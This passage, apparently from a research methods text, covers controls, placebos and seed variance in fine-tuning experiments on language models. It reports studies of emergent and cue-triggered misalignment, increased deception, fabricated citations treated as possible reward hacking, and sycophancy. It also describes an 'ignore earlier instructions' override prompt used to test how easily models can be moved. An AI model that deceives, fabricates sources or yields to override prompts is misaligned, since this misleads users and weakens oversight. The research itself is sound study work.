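Kaplan's most surprising result came from running the same trained copies with reasoning switched off. The next table shows the percentage-point change in aligned self-interest answers relative to the correct-advice control under the same setting.

| Share of harmful answers in training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
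| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | | | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, the copy trained on three-quarters harmful advice was about 1 point from its control, and the data were precise enough to place the true difference within about 3 points. With reasoning off, the same weights differed from the control by 30 points. The control in the first comparison was sound. It had the right questions and the right amount of training, and the null result correctly described the model with reasoning on. But that result did not describe how the model behaves when an operator turns reasoning off to save money. The reasoning setting is part of the estimand, and a matched control cannot make up for leaving it out.

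Very little reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate run, the 75% copy was 21 points below its control with no reasoning and 5 points below it with at most 256 tokens of reasoning, or a few sentences. That limit usually cut the model off before it had finished. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler also seemed to hide some of the change, but less of it, and it is less certain that the filler had any effect.

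Kaplan considers three explanations, which could all be partly right. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed mainly how the model answers directly. Reasoning may restore some of the effect of the model's earlier safety training. Reasoning also improves the answers of every copy, including the control, which leaves less room at the top of the scale for a difference to show, but this cannot account for a gap of 30 points. Misaligned reasoning was followed by an aligned answer in under 2% of cases, so the model was not plotting in its reasoning and then answering innocently.

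The result bears on the dispute about revealed and replaced preferences because the model's history is known. If the second explanation is right, harmful training gave the model a self-interested tendency, which reasoning suppressed until it was switched off. An evaluator who knew only the reasoning version might conclude that switching reasoning off had created the tendency. Under this explanation, it was already in the weights, as internal readings also suggested.

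Tests of the educational control similarly missed misalignment that appears only with certain prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the same educational dataset and found significant misalignment when the test prompts contained cues from the training prompts, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) had already found a weaker effect. Models trained on the educational data misbehaved a small fraction of the time when told "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", while the untrained model given the same sentence did not. The original null result therefore holds for ordinary prompts, but a legitimate request does not make insecure code harmless as training data.

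Diluting harmful data can hide its effect in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. When instructed to format its answers as Python strings, the model trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time, and the model trained on 90% did so 25.0% of the time. A developer comparing the 20% model with a clean control on the standard questions would have found almost no difference.

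These cases show that researchers need to test the control and the treated model under the same range of conditions, including some that resemble the suspect data. They are not evidence against using matched controls. No finite set of prompts can prove that two models behave alike everywhere.

### A hundred and four controls

Most studies train one or two controls, too few to show how often controls themselves go wrong. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, and trained a control for each of the 104 combinations. For twelve of the datasets, the control used the same prompts with good answers instead of bad ones.

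They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, among them deception, sycophancy and dangerous content, and expressed each change as a fraction of the room left for the model to get worse. If r is the rate of misbehaviour before training and r′ the rate after it, the shift is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r).

If a model deceives in 60% of cases before training and 80% afterwards, its deception rate has risen by 20 of a possible 40 percentage points, so Δ is 0.5. Negative values mean that the model improved.

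The harmful fine-tunes shifted by 0.233 on average and the controls by −0.023. Because the control average is close to zero, a frozen control would have given nearly the right answer for the collection as a whole. This is reassuring for the study's ranking of models, which uses the model before fine-tuning as its reference and the matched controls as a check.

One control, Ministral-3-14B trained on *secure* code, reached 0.275, which is worse than the average harmful fine-tune. No other control exceeded 0.090. Secure code was also the only control dataset that did not reuse the prompts of its harmful counterpart; it shared only the subject and format. Domingues and colleagues conclude that part of insecure code's apparent effect on this model may come from training on code in general. A second run also might not repeat the result, since they trained each model only once on each dataset.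 Either way, anyone who had trained only Ministral and compared it with a frozen copy would not have detected the problem.

Deception is the other exception. The harmful fine-tunes raised it by 0.429 relative to the original models, while the controls lowered it by 0.114. The gap between the treated and control models is therefore 0.543, about a quarter larger than the gap between the treated and original models. Training on good answers was also a treatment, and it seems to have made the control models more honest.

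### Placebos

A matched control usually replaces the bad content in the training data with good content. A placebo instead keeps the form of the data but removes the information in it, to test whether the model learned from the content or whether any data in the same form would have had the same effect.

In *Form, Not Content?*, İşcan (2026) used a placebo to test whether small code models can learn to repair their mistakes from records of past errors. The real training set held 1,964 examples, each pairing a programming task and a failed program with the error the program produced. For the placebo, İşcan shuffled the errors so that no task was paired with its own. This removed the connection between task and error but preserved the number of examples, their layout and the mix of error types. İşcan would credit the content of the records only if the model trained on real errors beat both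 the untrained model and the model trained on the placebo by margins fixed in advance.

On 40 hard tasks with four attempts each, the model trained on real errors solved 8, the same number as the untrained model, and the placebo model solved 10. İşcan cautions that this does not establish that the three are equivalent. The study did not test equivalence, and 40 tasks were probably too few to settle it. If training on real errors had produced a modest gain over the untrained model, comparison with the placebo model would have shown whether the errors themselves caused it.

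Matched controls can also be used for preference training. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, trained one model on 10,000 pairs of answers and a control on the same pairs, with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in a random half. The control was trained on the same text for the same number of steps, but had no consistent preference to learn. On new pairs, the first model favoured the preferred answer 65% of the time and the control 51%. Such a control is a very close match for testing whether preference data changed a model's values, but not a perfect one, because half of its pairs keep their original labels and the other half teach the opposite preference.

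Scrambled data may not be inert, because training on it still teaches a model to produce scrambled text. Altaf also trained models on Wikipedia articles with the words in random order, which leaves little to learn beyond how common each word is. The resulting change in the weights was more concentrated in a few directions than the change from training on instructions, intact articles or computer code, and Altaf could not establish why.

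### What cannot be matched at once

"The same amount of training" can mean the same amount of text or the same number of training steps, and a control that matches one may not match the other. Each step uses a batch of examples, so a dataset with longer examples takes fewer steps to cover the same amount of text. In Altaf's experiments, about 700 steps on Python files covered as much text as roughly 1,850 steps on instruction data. To match the number of steps instead, Altaf had to use 2.5 to 2.7 times as much code.

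The choice of control can affect the result. The weight changes from code and from instructions differed somewhat in shape, and the shorter code runs were a likely explanation. But when Altaf matched the number of steps, the difference grew. Running both controls ruled out too few steps as the cause, and it also showed that neither control was the only valid match.

Datasets with the same number of examples can still differ in the amount of text. Fraser and colleagues cut Alpaca to the same number of examples as Dolly, but Dolly's entries are longer, and training a commercial model on it cost $37.95, compared with $17.42 for Alpaca. Deleting the suspect examples gives the control less training. Repeating the remaining examples restores the length of the run, but the model then sees them more often. Adding new examples also restores the length, but they have effects of their own.

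Kaplan's design avoids most of this by exchanging answers to the same questions, but the answers probably still differ in how familiar they are to the model. An assistant already tends to give correct medical advice, so learning correct answers requires less change than learning harmful ones. In Fraser and colleagues' sham experiment, a model's own answers did little damage, which suggests that unfamiliarity matters in its own right. Part of T − M may therefore reflect how unfamiliar the answers were rather than how harmful. A control trained on equally unfamiliar but harmless answers, perhaps correct advice in an odd style, would help to separate the two.

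The two sets of training answers can also come from different writers. For a second test, on financial advice, Kaplan had only the risky answers and asked another model to write prudent ones of similar length and tone. Training on the risky advice lowered Llama's aligned self-interest answers by 41 points compared with this control. Style probably doesn't explain a gap that large, but it could explain the 6-point gap on Qwen, which was no longer distinguishable from noise when Kaplan excluded answers that took no clear position.

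Customers of commercial fine-tuning services cannot see everything the provider does, which makes matching a control harder. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's interface on the same kind of harmless data, it became less willing to fulfil unsafe requests, whereas the open models had become more willing. They suspect the cause is safeguards that OpenAI adds during or after training. If such safeguards respond to the content of the data, the provider would train differently on a harmful dataset and its benign control, even with identical settings.

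### Whether benign data is a neutral baseline

If training on correct advice weakens refusals and training on good answers reduces deception, then the matched control's training may also have altered its values. This is an objection to the whole method, because the experiment compares two changed models, neither of which has the preferences of the model the developer started with.

The premise is true, but it does not make T − M invalid. A control can change, as jrc argued about experiments on people, as long as it shows what would have happened under the alternative. Here, the alternative is training on correct answers to the same questions. For a company deciding whether to remove some data from its next training run, this is a more useful comparison than no further training, provided the company would really use those answers as the substitute.

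The objection does rule out describing M as the model "without any change in values". Suppose that the treated model and the control both become more deferential to authority, by the same amount, because both datasets consist of confident expert advice. T − M will then be zero for deference, however large the shift, and the shift will appear only in M − F. The frozen copy is therefore worth keeping in the experiment after training a matched control, and Kaplan's recommended procedure tests all three models for this purpose.

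A second benign control can show how much the choice of substitute matters. In Kaplan's data, one Llama model was fine-tuned on correct medical advice and another on prudent financial advice. Their self-interest scores differed by 1.4 points, though the margin of error allows a difference of up to 6.4. That uncertainty is small compared with the 31-point drop from harmful medical advice, but it could have accounted for all of a 5-point drop.

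Even an ideal matched control would not show how harmful fine-tuning changes a model. Kaplan adopts the view, which he credits to *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, that it erodes the model's existing alignment rather than teaching new conduct, so behavior that earlier training had suppressed returns. Other researchers propose that it strengthens a misaligned character already latent in the model, or that the model infers an intention from the data and adopts it. The matched control establishes that the harmful answers caused the 12-point fall in aligned self-interest answers, but the fall would be the same under each of these accounts.

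## How far apart two identical training runs end up

Two runs of the same recipe can differ by chance more than researchers expect. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek, and for several weeks they compared training data and schedules by the models' scores on 1,000 Greek questions. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the training seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Every effect of data or recipe that they had measured was smaller than this 7.7-point range, and they withdrew five conclusions.

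### Where the differences come from

Some of the variation comes from testing, such as the randomness in sampled answers that Kaplan's null test measured. Fraser and colleagues ran the same safety test five times on individual models and found that scores generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. A null test on the frozen copy alone may therefore understate the noise in its successor's scores. The choice of questions also adds a margin of about 3.4 points either way for a 1,000-question test like the Greek one.

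The training seed sets the order of the examples and often some of the starting weights. When Fraser and colleagues trained Llama on Dolly for four passes, the model fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another. *ufakzeka-1* (2026), which describes a small Turkish model, reports helpfulness scores of 75.2, 80.2 and 81.2 from three seeds of one recipe. The last fourteen checkpoints, across all recipes, ranged only from 75 to 82.

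Two training runs with the same seed can still differ because computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change a sum. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. Graphics processors add millions of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware and on how the software divides the work. A rounding difference in one training step changes the weights for the next step, and the two runs can drift apart.

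The same rounding affects a finished model. Servers process several users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which numbers are added. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) illustrates how this can change a model's chosen word from "eggs" to "butter" when the two are almost equally likely. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) attributes such variation on a single processor to batch size. The variation occurs even when the model always picks the most likely word. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports different outputs across twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, although 32-bit arithmetic almost eliminated the variation. Hardware and batch size are therefore among the settings that must be the same for a frozen control and its successor.

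### Why thousands of answers are still one run

More questions and more answers reduce the noise from testing, but they cannot show how another training run would have turned out. Suppose that runs of a recipe differ in their true scores with standard deviation σ, and that each answer adds independent noise with standard deviation s. If a developer trains R models and collects n answers from each, the variance of the average score is

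σ²/R + s²/(Rn).

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the first stays the same. With only one run (R = 1), the developer cannot estimate σ from the answers, however many questions the model is given.

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish an artifact, meaning one particular trained model, from the procedure that produced it. Tests of a single checkpoint support conclusions about the artifact. To support conclusions about the procedure, they trained the language model BERT 25 times with different seeds. Their statistical method repeatedly draws random samples of both the runs and the test questions, so the margin of error reflects variation in both. When a change can be applied to an existing checkpoint, they recommend applying it to several checkpoints and comparing each result with the checkpoint it started from. This partly cancels out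 peculiarities that the two models in each pair share.

### Twenty runs and one unrewarded habit

Run-to-run variation is especially a problem for the dispositions that safety researchers care about, because training rewards often ignore them. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, studied whether a model admits that its attempt at a problem has failed. In their main task, the model must combine four numbers to reach a target. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 865 correct solutions and 135 examples that reported failure. They then trained it by reinforcement learning for 300 steps, rewarding correct solutions but not admissions of failure.

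Models from twenty training runs that differed only in their seeds solved between 34% and 49% of the test attempts and admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. The standard deviation across runs was 3.9 times as large for the admission rate as for the solving rate. Feng and colleagues collected 480 answers from each model, but they treat the retraining run as the unit of analysis and never count prompts or sampled answers as extra runs.

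The starting checkpoint admitted 68% of its failures. Of the twenty trained models, ten admitted a larger share and ten admitted a smaller share. A developer who had trained once and compared the result with the frozen starting checkpoint could have reported that reinforcement learning makes this model more candid or less candid, depending on the seed. Either report would have been true of that checkpoint, but one run would not have shown what the training recipe does in general.

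To find out when runs diverge, Feng and colleagues saved the complete state of a run at step 150, including the weights, the optimiser's running averages and the random-number generators. They restored that state ten times, kept the order of the problems fixed, and changed only the randomness in the answers the model generated during the rest of training. By step 300, the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 11% to 88% across the ten continuations. This was the widest range in eight such tests, four of which tracked a neutral sentence instead of an admission. The median standard deviation within a test was 10 percentage points.

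Another experiment kept the seed fixed and changed only how the software split each batch. The split makes no difference in exact arithmetic, so only rounding could make the runs differ. Six splits gave admission rates from 19% to 85%. Five repetitions of one run with the same split all matched it bit for bit. Exact repeatability on one machine is therefore no evidence that a result is stable, because each repetition reproduces the same rounding errors.

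These results make it harder to claim that training revealed a preference the checkpoint already had. If some continuations of one checkpoint end near one extreme and others near the opposite extreme, such a preference alone cannot explain where any one of them ended.

Runs seem to vary more in a behaviour when training specifies it less firmly. Feng and colleagues taught models to say "Thanks for the question" in a random half of the examples, and after reinforcement learning its frequency ranged from 0 to 90% across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to say it, 19 of 20 runs said it every time they should have. Small trials with Gemma and Phi models did not show the large spread, and eight runs with a different reinforcement-learning algorithm stayed between 67% and 81%. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the admission rate varied widely across runs, but so did the ability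 to solve the problems.

### An exact twin and a near twin

For other outcomes the seed hardly matters. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured how much training on a document once improves a model's prediction of it. They reran a late stage of OLMo 2 1B's training, which covered 50 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random, into the data. The Allen Institute for AI had released its own run of this stage with the same seed. That run used the same data in the same order, except where the inserted documents had replaced something, so it served as the exact counterfactual. The institute had also released a run with the same data and another seed.

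| Control for the treated run | Average effect, nats per token | Standardised effect | Chance of ranking an inserted document above a held-out one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same seed | +0.0221 | 0.71 | 76.7% |
| Different seed | +0.0221 | 0.68 | 74.5% |

A nat is a unit of log-probability, and an increase of 0.0221 nats means the model assigned each token about 2% more probability. The standardised effect is the average divided by the standard deviation across pairs. These figures cover the 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and the model then saw it once.

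The agreement shows that the run with another seed was almost as good a control as the exact twin. On text that had not been inserted, the two controls differed by 0.0001 nats on average. But this training optimises text prediction, and the estimate averages over thousands of documents, so the result does not establish that the same holds for an unrewarded habit such as admitting failure. There was also only one treated run, so the coin flips support a conclusion about the inserted documents in that run but do not show how much the effect would vary if the whole treatment were repeated.

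### Subtracting twice

Even an exact twin can mislead if the experimenter subtracts only once. The held-out documents in Banaei and colleagues' experiment gained 0.0243 nats per token relative to the same-seed control, although neither run had trained on them. The treated run had read many similar documents, and these improved its predictions of the whole subject. The inserted documents gained about 0.0464. Subtracting the held-out gain leaves the effect of having read the document itself:

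0.0464 − 0.0243 = 0.0221.

This is a difference-in-differences estimate. The first subtraction compares two runs on the same document, and the second removes the treatment's effect on comparable untreated documents. The method assumes that this side effect is the same size for both groups, which is true on average because documents were assigned to the groups by coin flip.

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, applied the method to a single piece of text. They trained GPT-2, a small, older language model, from scratch with eight seeds. For each seed, they made four runs that were bit-identical up to step 199 of 9,536. At step 200, they replaced one of the 256 texts in the batch in three of the runs. One run received a passage about Jimmie Nicol, who briefly drummed for the Beatles, another a passage about an invented pianist called Gizmo Harrington, and the third random characters.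 The fourth run, the twin, kept the original batch.

Let H, N and T be the prediction errors of the Harrington run, the Nicol run and the twin on the Harrington passage. The Harrington run's advantage over the twin is T − H, and the Nicol run's is T − N. The difference between them is

(T − H) − (T − N) = N − H.

The twin cancels out, as does any effect that the two replacements share, including that of the surrounding text, which was the same for both passages and which the twin never saw. Fifty steps after the replacement, N − H averaged 0.0389 nats, and the corresponding difference for the Nicol passage averaged 0.0437. Both differences had the same sign in all eight seeds. The passage has 194 tokens, but the significance test uses only eight differences, one per seed.

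By the end of training, the estimates were +0.0095 and −0.0093, and neither was distinguishable from zero. For Harrington, the design could reliably detect a final difference as small as 0.025, so it would have detected an effect of the original size. For Nicol, the smallest difference it could reliably detect was 0.079, so that null result is much weaker evidence of no effect. Comparing a run only with its twin would have been misleading, because at the last step one run differed from its twin by 0.0522 nats on a passage it had never read.

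### How large a difference has to be

A difference between two checkpoints supports a claim about the recipe only if it exceeds the spread between repeated runs. If results follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, two runs of the same recipe differ by more than about 2.8σ only 5% of the time. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated σ at 4.4 points from three runs, so two recipes tried once each would have to differ by about 12 points. With so few runs, the 95% interval for σ is wide, from 2.3 to 27.7 points. A frozen control doesn't vary from run to run, so a single run compared with it has to differ by only about 2σ.

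Averaging over runs makes smaller effects detectable. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that detecting a 6.3-point effect nine times out of ten would take about 11 runs of each recipe, and detecting a 3.2-point effect as reliably would take about 40. They established one difference of 6.9 points, even though it was smaller than their range between seeds, because it came from 15 separately trained models.

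Suppose the developer in the refusal example repeats both the treated run and the matched control with five seeds. The table gives invented counts of refusals out of 100 harmful requests.

| Seed (invented data) | With refusal examples | Matched control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 60 | 25 |
| 2 | 70 | 62 | 8 |
| 3 | 77 | 66 | 11 |
| 4 | 74 | 55 | 19 |
| 5 | 69 | 57 | 12 |
| Average | 75 | 60 | 15 |

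The differences have a standard deviation of 6.9, so the standard error is 6.9/√5, or 3.1. With five pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 6 to 24. The refusal examples do raise refusals, but the original figure of 25 came from a favourable seed. Collecting 10,000 independent answers from each model in the first pair would have given 25 with a margin of about 1 point, which would still have overstated the recipe's effect. If a rival recipe, tried once, gave 82 refusals, that would be 7 above the current recipe's average but within its range of 69 to 85, so it would not be a reason to switch.

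### When nobody can afford a second run

The developer of a frontier model usually has one training run and its earlier checkpoints. Comparing them shows how that run changed that model, provided the difference exceeds the noise from testing. This is enough for many decisions, since they concern only the model the company will release. The comparison does not show that the training method makes models more honest or more cautious in general, or that the next model trained with it will change in the same direction.

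A developer can estimate part of the spread by saving a run's full state and repeating only the last part of the run, as Feng and colleagues did. This leaves out variation from earlier stages, which can be considerable. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 150 small models and attributed 32% of the variance in average refusal to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed, with wide margins of error on both.

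Repeating the recipe on a smaller model takes less compute, but the spread may not carry over to a larger model or a modified recipe. For example, Feng and colleagues reduced the standard deviation of their admission rate from 0.189 to 0.089 by adding a penalty for drifting from the starting model on failed attempts.

Randomising ingredients within a single run, as Banaei and colleagues did with documents, can measure many small effects without a second run of the treatment. This works only when each ingredient has its own outcome, such as how well the model predicts that document. A refusal rate is a property of the whole model, so randomising within the run cannot show what the rate would have been without the treatment.

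## Comparing the stages of one training process

A developer who can afford only one training run can still compare the checkpoints saved during it. Asking each checkpoint the same questions shows when a behaviour appeared, which narrows the search for its cause. The comparison is weaker evidence of what each stage does, because every stage after the first trains a model that earlier stages have already changed.

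### When a behaviour appears

*Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the stances that models take on value-laden questions through post-training. SFT moved a model's stances towards those in its training examples, and preference optimisation on widely used datasets then changed them little or not at all, because the preferred and rejected answers in those datasets tend to express similar values. When the researchers built pairs whose answers expressed sharply different values, the same methods overrode what SFT had taught. A developer who compared only the checkpoints trained on the usual datasets might wrongly conclude that preference optimisation does not affect values.

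A checkpoint can also resemble its neighbours without resembling the finished model. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) traced which questions lead a model to defer to a user's opinion. In one model family, this pattern held from one pretraining checkpoint to the next but did not predict the final model's pattern well, because post-training changed which questions produced more deference than others.

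The most carefully planned comparison of stages is *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, which fixed its hypotheses and analysis before any model answered a question. It tests the idea that post-training teaches models to invent sources by rewarding answers that look well sourced. Twelve checkpoints answered 900 questions on law, science and medicine. A third of the questions had well-known sources, a third had real but obscure ones, and a third had none.

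On questions with obscure sources, the estimated share of answers containing a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for the final stage. Most of the increase came between the base model and SFT. The results did not support the study's prediction that the rise would be steepest for these questions, where a source exists but the model is unlikely to remember it. The odds of fabrication grew only 1.09 times as fast per stage as on questions with well-known sources (95% interval 0.98 to 1.21), and adding three more checkpoints did not change this conclusion.

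The large overall rise in fabricated citations is hard to interpret because base models seldom cite anything. The OLMo base model gave a citation in 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76% for the final OLMo model, so it could not have fabricated one in more than 5.3%. Its good score therefore comes partly from failing to do the task.

A second experiment kept each checkpoint fixed and changed the prompt. Asking for at least two citations raised fabrication from 34% to 74% in the post-trained models and lowered it from 9% to 1% in the base models. This is good evidence that post-trained models respond differently to the request, but it does not show which part of post-training causes the difference. Ordinary instruction-following could account for it. According to the study, attributing the difference to the reward would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

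### What a single sequence leaves out

Suppose a developer trains a base model with SFT and then with preference optimisation. To measure what SFT contributed to the final model, the developer would need a fourth model, trained with preference optimisation alone. The table gives invented refusal counts, out of 100 harmful requests, for two recipes that look the same from the saved checkpoints.

| Training received | Recipe A | Recipe B |
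|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 20 | 20 |
| SFT | 50 | 50 |
| SFT, then preference optimisation | 80 | 80 |
| Preference optimisation alone (never trained) | 25 | 75 |

In both series, the refusal counts are 20, 50 and 80, so each stage seems to add 30 refusals. Without SFT, however, preference optimisation adds only 5 refusals in recipe A but 55 in recipe B. If the developer dropped SFT, recipe A would therefore lose 55 refusals and recipe B would lose 5. Testing the three saved checkpoints cannot show which recipe the developer has.

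The order of the stages matters as well as their presence. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) expresses this as

U_B(U_A(π)) ≠ U_A(U_B(π)),

where π is the starting model and U_A and U_B are two training stages. One reason is that in reinforcement learning a model learns from answers it generates itself. An earlier stage changes those answers, and so changes the data that the later stage trains on. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026), which plots the released stages of one Llama-based series along a line, accordingly warns that the line "is not a causal stage decomposition".

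### Five sequences instead of one

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models through five sequences of training stages to separate each stage's effect from the effects of earlier training. They drew their questions from OpinionQA, a collection of American survey questions with the answers of different demographic groups. They kept only the questions on which two groups' most common answers differ: 200 for political party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

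For each of these divisions, the researchers built eleven training sets. One group's answers made up 0% of the examples in the first set, 10% in the second, and so on up to 100%, and the other group's answers made up the rest. The training sets contained 25 rewordings of each question, and they held some questions out of training altogether.

They trained the base models Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B. Every training sequence began with SFT, because a base model first has to learn to answer with an option number. One sequence stopped there. The others continued with DPO alone, GRPO alone, DPO then GRPO, or GRPO then DPO. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

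Liu and colleagues measured a model's preference with an agreement score,

Agr = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gives the first and the second group's majority answer. If a model sides with Democrats on 60 questions and Republicans on 30, and gives some other answer to 10, its score is 60/90, or 0.67. A score of 0.5 means that it favours neither group.

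On questions that the training covered, all five sequences exaggerated the imbalance in the data. The choice of sequence affected the amount of exaggeration more than the choice of model or demographic division. The two sequences that used all three methods differed only in the order of DPO and GRPO, but they gave different results. The one ending with GRPO exaggerated the imbalance least of all five, while the one ending with DPO exaggerated it strongly. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes a model so confident that its sampled answers are nearly all the same, which leaves GRPO few differences to learn from. DPO takes both answers in each pair from the dataset, so an earlier GRPO stage does not weaken it in this way.

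They then tested how well each method erases a model's existing preference. They used SFT on the party questions to train eleven Llama checkpoints, whose Democratic agreement scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. They put each checkpoint through the sequences, varying the share of Democratic opinions in the last stage from 0% to 100%.

A second round of SFT could erase any of the starting preferences. All eleven checkpoints crossed 0.5 when the new data was between 40% and 60% Democratic. DPO preserved much more of them. Balanced data left the checkpoints close to their starting preferences, and neutralising an extreme preference took a clear majority of opposing opinions. In the sequences that included GRPO, some checkpoints did not reach 0.5 with any mixture. The starting preference kept the most influence when SFT was followed by DPO and then GRPO.

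In these results, the effect of the last stage depends on the checkpoint it starts from. With the same data and method, a second round of SFT on balanced opinions lowers the score of the most Democratic checkpoint by about 0.5, raises that of the most Republican one by about 0.5, and barely changes that of a neutral one. Subtracting the previous checkpoint's score gives the right effect for each model, but a developer who had only one of them could not predict the effect on the others.

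### Equal scores, different histories

Liu and colleagues also tried to push finished models towards the opposing group's answers. They added to the prompt either a statement attributing the opposing answer to a source or an instruction to ignore earlier instructions and give that answer. In other tests, they steered the model's internal activity towards the opposing answers, scaled down the weight changes from the last training stage, or trained the model further on opposing answers. The flip rate is the percentage of answers that switched to the opposing group's answer, out of those that originally matched the favoured group's. The table covers Llama models that had two stages of training and finished on the Democratic side.

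| Preference after the first stage | Opposing answer endorsed | Instruction to override | Internal steering | Last stage scaled down | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 9% | 39% | 30% | 13% | 29% |
| Democratic | 2% | 14% | 8% | 1% | 26% |
| Republican | 1% | 2% | 5% | 59% | 37% |

Models that had begun as Republican were the hardest to move with a prompt and the easiest to move by scaling down the last stage. The second result follows partly from the method, since scaling down the stage that made a model Democratic tends to restore its earlier preference. That explanation does not apply to further training, which, among models with three stages, flipped 83% of the answers of those that had begun as Republican and 28% of the answers of those that had been Democratic throughout. The earlier preference no longer showed in the agreement score, but it seems to have made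 the models easier to turn back.

The comparison groups models broadly, counting any with a score above 0.6 as "Democratic", so some of the differences may reflect how strong the final preference was. The flip rates also come from one base model and one political division. Another of the study's experiments matched the scores more closely, comparing Llama checkpoints whose agreement scores were within 0.1 of each other. Liu and colleagues trained smaller models on these checkpoints' answers to ordinary tasks such as mathematics problems. The smaller models picked up the checkpoints' opinions, and how much they picked up varied with the checkpoint's training sequence.

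Training history can also affect how fast a model learns. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, adapted an experiment from animal psychology in which two dogs received identical shocks but only one could stop them. He trained pairs of copies of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on a game with two buttons. One copy's rewards depended on its answers, while the other copy received the same rewards whatever it answered. Both copies then learned a new version of the game.

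The copies whose rewards had depended on their answers improved more in all eight pairs, by an average of 4.0 percentage points of expected reward. This advantage did not show in their scores before the new task. On two of the four answer sequences they had to learn, they started 2.4 and 0.9 points behind their twins, but after four training steps they were 9.7 and 12.2 points ahead. By the sixteenth step the twins had caught up, so a developer who tested them only then would have missed the difference.

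In that experiment, the two copies in each pair had also practised different answers, so Schulz ran another experiment, with 16 pairs, in which both copies trained on the same prewritten answers and received the same number of rewards. The copy whose rewards followed a rule again learned a new task faster in every pair, by 8.7 points on average. It also started 2.9 points ahead. The measured gain excludes this lead, but the lead may have helped it learn.

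For the first experiment, Schulz used a mathematical approximation to separate the copies' starting answers from the way a training step changes those answers. By this approximation, almost all of the advantage came from how the copies responded to training. The models were small and played toy games, and their starting scores were close but not equal.

*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) comes closer to comparing checkpoints with equal scores. It matched checkpoints on instruction following, refusals and capability after SFT, then gave them identical DPO or GRPO training. Some lost more of their tendency to refuse than others, because of differences in the last part of their pretraining that the usual tests had not detected.

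Two checkpoints with equal scores are not interchangeable as controls, because they may respond differently to the same training. Suppose that checkpoints P and Q both refuse 80 harmful requests out of 100, and that the same harmless training would lower P to 70 and Q to 50. A developer who trains Q on suspect data and uses P, trained on harmless data, as the control could find a gap of 20 even if the suspect data had no more effect than the harmless data. A developer who has lost the file for Q can still start both arms of the experiment from P, but the experiment will then measure the data's effect on P rather than on Q.

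### The same extra training for everyone

Some researchers try to remove differences in preparation by giving every model the same extra training before the test. The best-known demonstration is Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They compared 56 base models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They suspected that newer models did well partly because their developers had included more exam-like material in pretraining. They modelled accuracy A as

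A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε,

where C is the computation used in pretraining, c is the level at which models begin to beat chance, r is the accuracy of random guessing and ε is noise. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at the same amount of computation.

The lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data for each test, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The lead fell to half a point on each test, which was indistinguishable from zero.

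The researchers also reproduced the effect by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the same kind of test preparation material. These copies led the unmodified originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. After further training of both groups, each lead fell to 0.6 points. This makes it much more plausible that test preparation explains the newer models' advantage, although the original comparison could not randomise which models had received this preparation.

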